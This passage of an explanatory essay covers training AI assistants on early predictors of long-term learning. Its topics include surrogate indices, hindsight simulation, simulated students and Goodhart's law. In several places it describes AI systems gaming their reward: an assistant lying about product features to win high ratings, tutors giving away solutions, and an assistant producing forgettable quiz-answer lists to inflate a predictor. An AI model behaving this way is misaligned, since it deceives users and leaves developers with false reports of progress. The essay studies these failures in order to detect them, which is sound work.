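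The method requires random assignment in the experiment, comparability, and surrogacy. Comparability means that the early signals have the same relation to the late outcome in both data sets. Surrogacy means that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early signals. Among people with the same signals and background, knowing who got the treatment should then not help predict the late outcome. Nobody can check surrogacy from the two data sets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

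Roediger and Karpicke's comparison of rereading with self-testing is an example of surrogacy failing. The middle row applies the made-up index above to their real results.

| | Rereading | Self-testing | Advantage of self-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled after 5 minutes | 81% | 75% | −6 points |
| Predicted for a week later | 50.5% | 47.5% | −3 points |
| Recalled after a week | 42% | 56% | +14 points |

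Self-testing made the memories last longer, but the first test didn't detect this. A developer who relied on the index would have trained the assistant to use the worse method. Statisticians call a reversal like this the surrogate paradox. Adding a signal for whether people had practised recalling the material could fix the prediction, if enough people in the past data had done so.

The prediction can be wrong even if the early signals capture the whole effect. Voters who follow politics score higher both right after the conversation and a month later, whatever the assistant tells them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that ignoring such hidden causes leads to overestimates of the late effect. Suppose voters who score 10 points higher on the early test score 5 points higher on the late one, but 3 of those 5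 points reflect an interest in politics. A version of the assistant that raises the early score by 10 points would then raise the late score by only 2, rather than the predicted 5.

Online platforms have the most experience with early predictors. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest predictor, an early measurement of the outcome itself.

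More elaborate predictors sometimes do better. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index became indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of revenue. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone did not detectably beat existing practice. But Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between the index and the true outcome had little statistical power.

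The platforms' optimism may not apply to knowledge. They mostly measure use, and the known reversals often involve quality. For example, Facebook switched off some of its clickbait-limiting ranking terms for a random group of users. The group was more active after a month but less active after two years. Teaching may be closer to this case than to a typical Netflix experiment, since spacing and self-testing can lower scores at first and raise them later.

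### Which early signals might work

The most direct candidate is a short unaided test straight after the conversation. It measures knowledge and can use the same kind of answer key as the delayed test. But taking the test is also practice, so the developer would learn to predict the delayed scores of people who had taken a quiz. It might be worth holding the test two days later instead. By then, people who tested themselves had already overtaken those who reread, and the developer would still get the result almost four weeks before a one-month test.

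The user's own explanation could also predict the delayed score, if someone marks it against a checklist, as with the free-text answers described earlier. Writing an explanation is also practice, so a developer should ask only some users for one.

Features of the transcript are the easiest signal to collect because they require nothing from the user. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) looked for features associated with learning in 397 political conversations between 152 people and a chatbot. The conversations were about news articles on subjects such as crime and unemployment. Participants answered questions about their knowledge and confidence before and after each one.

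When explanations made up more of the chatbot's replies, people gained more confidence (z = 4.58, where anything beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant). They did not gain detectably more knowledge, and the estimate was slightly negative (z = −1.64). The only significant link between explanations and knowledge was indirect, through the user's engagement, which Furniturewala and colleagues measured with words such as "think" and "realize". That link was also negative (z = −2.25), so more explanation went with less learning, although they take it as evidence that explanations help people learn by engaging them.

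The amount of explanation wasn't randomized, so the chatbot may have explained more to people who were struggling. The second test also came in the same session, so the results don't show what predicts knowledge weeks later. Even so, they are a good reason not to reward a model for explaining more, which could make users more confident but no better informed. Rewarding signs of engagement would also be risky, because an assistant could prompt them by ending every reply with "What do you think?"

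Longer conversations were associated with more learning among people who used many reflective words or felt able to understand politics, but not detectably among others. A predictor that treats conversation length the same way for everyone would therefore be wrong about many people.

### Why return visits don't show that people learned

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, already trains its recommendations on early predictors of whether people will return. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company chose them. The team started with people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the team looked for behaviour that came before this rise.

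Given two people, only one of whom became more active, the team's model could identify that person 65 to 70 per cent of the time. That accuracy is weak for predicting what an individual will do but useful across millions of people. Some signals predicted more activity under one calculation and less under another. More clicks predicted more activity later when the team ranked them against each person's own history, but less once it adjusted for how much content the person had seen. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted more activity under both calculations.

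Rewarding the home-page recommendations for deeper sessions increased sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36 per cent and weekly active users by 0.1 per cent. The team also penalized images that people opened and closed within a second. This improved overall results on the home page, but less active users were returning less, which the team learned from longer measurement and would have missed with the predictor alone. The team shortened the limit to half a second for those users, and retention then moved in the right direction for both groups.

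Even a perfect predictor of return visits would be the wrong target for an assistant. Our voter may return because the explanation was clear, because he is still confused, or because the assistant agreed with him. He may also stay away because one conversation told him all he needed. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment that deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. People first put more effort into rewording their searches, and only gradually came back less often. Similarly, a model rewarded for further questions could learn to answer the first one only partly.

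### Showing the evaluator what happened next

Instead of predicting a late outcome from early signals, a developer can simulate the outcome and ask for a rating afterwards. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They mainly tested it with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Training went as follows:

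1. A language model plays a customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and talks to the assistant.
2. The simulated customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. Another model, the world model, simulates the result, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. The simulated customer compares two such conversations in the light of their results and picks the better one.
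5. The developer trains the assistant to produce the preferred kind of conversation.

Ordinary training skips the third step, so the customer has to guess how the purchase will turn out. Liang and colleagues describe the difference with two quantities:

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit, given what the world model predicts.

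Suppose a suitable product is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1. If the assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution and the customer is 90 per cent sure the claim is true, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The hindsight value is −1 if the world model has access to the television's actual features. Lying can raise the foresight value but doesn't change the hindsight value of a given purchase, because the world model's prediction doesn't use the conversation.

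Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of the same model on 200 real people, about 100 per version. Participants questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated it from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. In the table, true utility is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Regret is the share who regretted their decision, which the team measured by letting buyers return the product.

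| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings did not differ clearly between the versions, although people who used the ordinary version would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in utility is 0.4 to 0.8. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, so the size of the benefit could be quite different for other purchases.

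Liang and colleagues simulated purchases and did not test what anyone knew or remembered. A version for beliefs could simulate our voter four weeks later, have him fill in his ballot from memory, and show the evaluator whether he voted as he intended. The facts would have to come from a source such as the official guide. If the model supplied them and wrongly treated a yes vote as a vote to repeal the law, it would be rewarded for teaching users the same mistake.

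Simulating what the voter remembers is harder. Liang and colleagues could withhold the conversation from the world model because the assistant's words can't change whether a television has 8K resolution. But the assistant's words do affect what the voter remembers, so a simulator of his memory needs the conversation as input. The assistant can then learn to exploit the simulator's errors about memory.

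### Training on a simulated learner

Developers of AI tutors already train them on simulated students. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, had one language model tutor another in mathematics. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the same problem several times with the conversation still in view, and other models judged the teaching. The reward was

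reward = share of attempts solved − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0).

The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty for bad teaching. Suppose a tutor that gives away the answer gets the student to solve the problem 90 per cent of the time, and one that gives hints gets 60 per cent. If the judges reject only the giveaway, the tutor that gives hints receives the higher reward when λ exceeds 0.3.

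| Penalty λ | Rise in problems solved | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Judged only by problems solved, the best tutor was the one that nearly always gave away the solution.

Macina and colleagues, whose simulated student faced a new problem with the tutor's words hidden, rewarded the normalised learning gain:

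gain = (share solved after − share solved before) / (1 − share solved before).

A student who goes from 40 to 55 per cent has a gain of 0.25. If the score falls, the formula uses the plain difference between the two scores. Conversations in which the tutor said something false or gave the student the solution received a fixed penalty instead.

This gain is a poor way to tell good tutors from bad ones. Among the models that Macina and colleagues compared, the competent tutors had gains of 0.19 to 0.29, but two that gave away the solution in at least 83 per cent of conversations still reached 0.13 and 0.14. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain came from the student's own attempts, and they rely on separate benchmarks to judge teaching quality. Those benchmarks use AI judges and recorded or simulated conversations, so they don't show whether real students would learn more.

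A simulator can also learn from real students. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on records of chess games, English essays and mathematics answers, then adapted them to 60 individuals. Their chess simulators predicted a player's move 51 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a specialised chess model and 23 per cent for GPT‑5.4 with a description of the player. In mathematics, the simulators matched 64 per cent of answers, only slightly more than GPT‑5.4's 61 per cent.

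Yang and colleagues also measured responsiveness, which is how often a simulator switches to the correct answer after a tutor's advice. Their chess simulators switched 91 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for GPT‑5.4. But the simulators were scored against the right move, and there was no record of how the real players would have responded to the advice, because a language model had written it. A simulator that always took good advice would score 100 per cent, even though it would be far easier to teach than most people.

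As a proof of concept, a chess tutor was trained using a simulator that had itself been trained on many players' records. The tutor saw a real player's mistake and gave advice, the simulator chose a new move, and a chess engine measured the improvement. Competitive players then rated the advice without knowing which tutor had written it.

| Tutor's reward | Advice without a misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
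|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT‑5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Simulator trained on real games | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with the new simulator scored best on every measure, but the simulator may not be the only reason. This tutor was also the only one whose reward included checks on teaching style and on whether the advice described the board correctly, and the players rated similar qualities. No one tested whether people who read the advice played better afterwards.

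### What a simulated learner would have to forget

A language model playing a student doesn't forget as people do. It can use every word of the conversation while the text is in its input, and none of it once the developer removes the text. Macina and colleagues' test combined these extremes by removing all the tutor's words from the student model's input and keeping all the student's. Yang and colleagues leave forgetting to future work.

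To predict our voter's score after four weeks, a simulator would need to start with only what he knew before the conversation, even though the underlying model may already know the law. It would have to lose details gradually, lose fewer of those he had practised recalling, and make human mistakes, such as remembering that the vote concerns a rent law but swapping the meanings of yes and no. The vocabulary simulator described earlier had millions of records of people remembering and forgetting single words. No comparable collection exists for what people retain from open-ended conversations.

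A developer can first check a simulator of memory against known experiments. The simulator should reproduce, without being told to, the finding that rereading leads to higher scores soon after studying but self-testing leads to higher scores later. It should also reproduce the benefit of spacing out study sessions, as measured at different delays. If the simulator is a language model, its training data may include descriptions of these experiments, so the developer should then test it on new delayed scores from real people.

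Evidence on how faithfully existing simulators imitate students is mostly discouraging. Adak and colleagues review comparisons which found that simulated students differed from real ones in the mistakes they made, how they talked and how they learned. Teachers also found them unrealistically attentive. Errors like these tend to make the tutor look more effective than it is. For training, it matters most that different teaching changes the simulated student as it would change a real one, and a simulator can fail at this even if it imitates a student's usual mistakes well.

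### When a good predictor stops working

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Training a model on a predictor readily causes this, because training reinforces anything that raises the prediction, even if the delayed score doesn't rise.

Suppose an assistant can get users a high quiz score straight after the conversation in two ways. It can explain the rent law properly, which leaves them 8 points better informed a month later, or it can end with a one-line list of likely quiz answers, which they soon forget. In past conversations, 95 per cent of the high scores came from explanations, so the predictor learns that a high score predicts an average gain of 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 points a month later. The list is easier to produce, and training makes it much more common.

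| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| High scores that came from explanations | 95% | 20% |
| Predicted gain a month later | 7.6 points | 7.6 points |
| Actual gain a month later | 7.6 points | 1.6 points |

The developer could have tested the predictor on thousands of new conversations before training and found it accurate. The predictor still fails because training changed how users reach a high score.

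In Liang and colleagues' simulations, the assistant's ratings likewise rose during ordinary training while the simulated customers' true utility fell below zero. Sigerson and colleagues give an example from online platforms. If activity after 7 days has predicted activity after 60, a team can raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification that day, but this does little for activity on day 60.

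Using several signals makes it harder for the assistant to raise its reward without leaving the user better informed. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but not when they are clickbait. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error. A developer could likewise combine a quiz with the user's own explanation. But the assistant may eventually learn to raise both anyway, so the developer would still have to check the real outcome.

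### Rechecking the predictor with real delayed tests

The remedy is to keep collecting a smaller number of real delayed scores. After each round of training, the developer randomly gives some users the new version and others the version from before training. Four weeks later, both groups take an unaided test, and the developer subtracts each person's predicted score from the actual one. If the predictor still works, the average error should be the same in both groups. If the model has learned to raise the predicted score without raising the actual one, the new version's users will do worse than predicted.

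The number of people needed follows from the earlier sample-size formula. If predicted and actual scores have a correlation of r, the prediction errors vary less than the scores themselves, so

n per group = 15.7 × (1 − r²) / d²,

where d is the smallest error in the predicted gain, in SDs, that the developer wants to detect with 80 per cent power. The costs assume the same academic rates and 70 per cent return rate as before.

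| Error to detect | Returning people per group, r = 0.6 | Returning people per group, r = 0.3 | Cost, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 250 | 360 | $5,200 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,000 | 1,430 | $20,700 |
| 0.05 SD | 4,020 | 5,720 | $83,000 |

A developer who checked for errors of 0.1 SD every four weeks would need about 26,000 delayed scores a year, costing roughly $270,000. That is less than 0.3 per cent of the 10 million scores considered earlier for direct training. But if the predicted gain from a round of training is only 0.05 SD, this check would usually miss the error even if there were no real gain. Comparing every fourth or fifth version with the same starting version is more informative, because the predicted gains will have added up by then.

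The checks can also improve the predictor. Sigerson and colleagues' experts preferred predictors learned from randomised experiments, which avoid the problem of hidden causes such as an interest in politics. Learning a predictor this way requires at least as many long-run experiments as there are early signals. With 13 checks a year, a developer could roughly estimate the weights of a few signals.

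Chance can make an early signal look like a better predictor of the delayed score than it is. If the new version's group happens to include more people who follow politics, its early and late scores will both be high. The developer can avoid this by randomly splitting the users in each experiment into two halves and measuring the early effect in one and the late effect in the other.

Some of the tested conversations should be a random sample, so that the predictor's average error on them reflects ordinary users. The developer can also test conversations to which the predictor gives unusually high scores, where tricks are most likely to turn up, and analyse them separately. If a check fails, the developer should correct the predictor and resume training from the last version of the model that passed, because the current version has already learned the trick.
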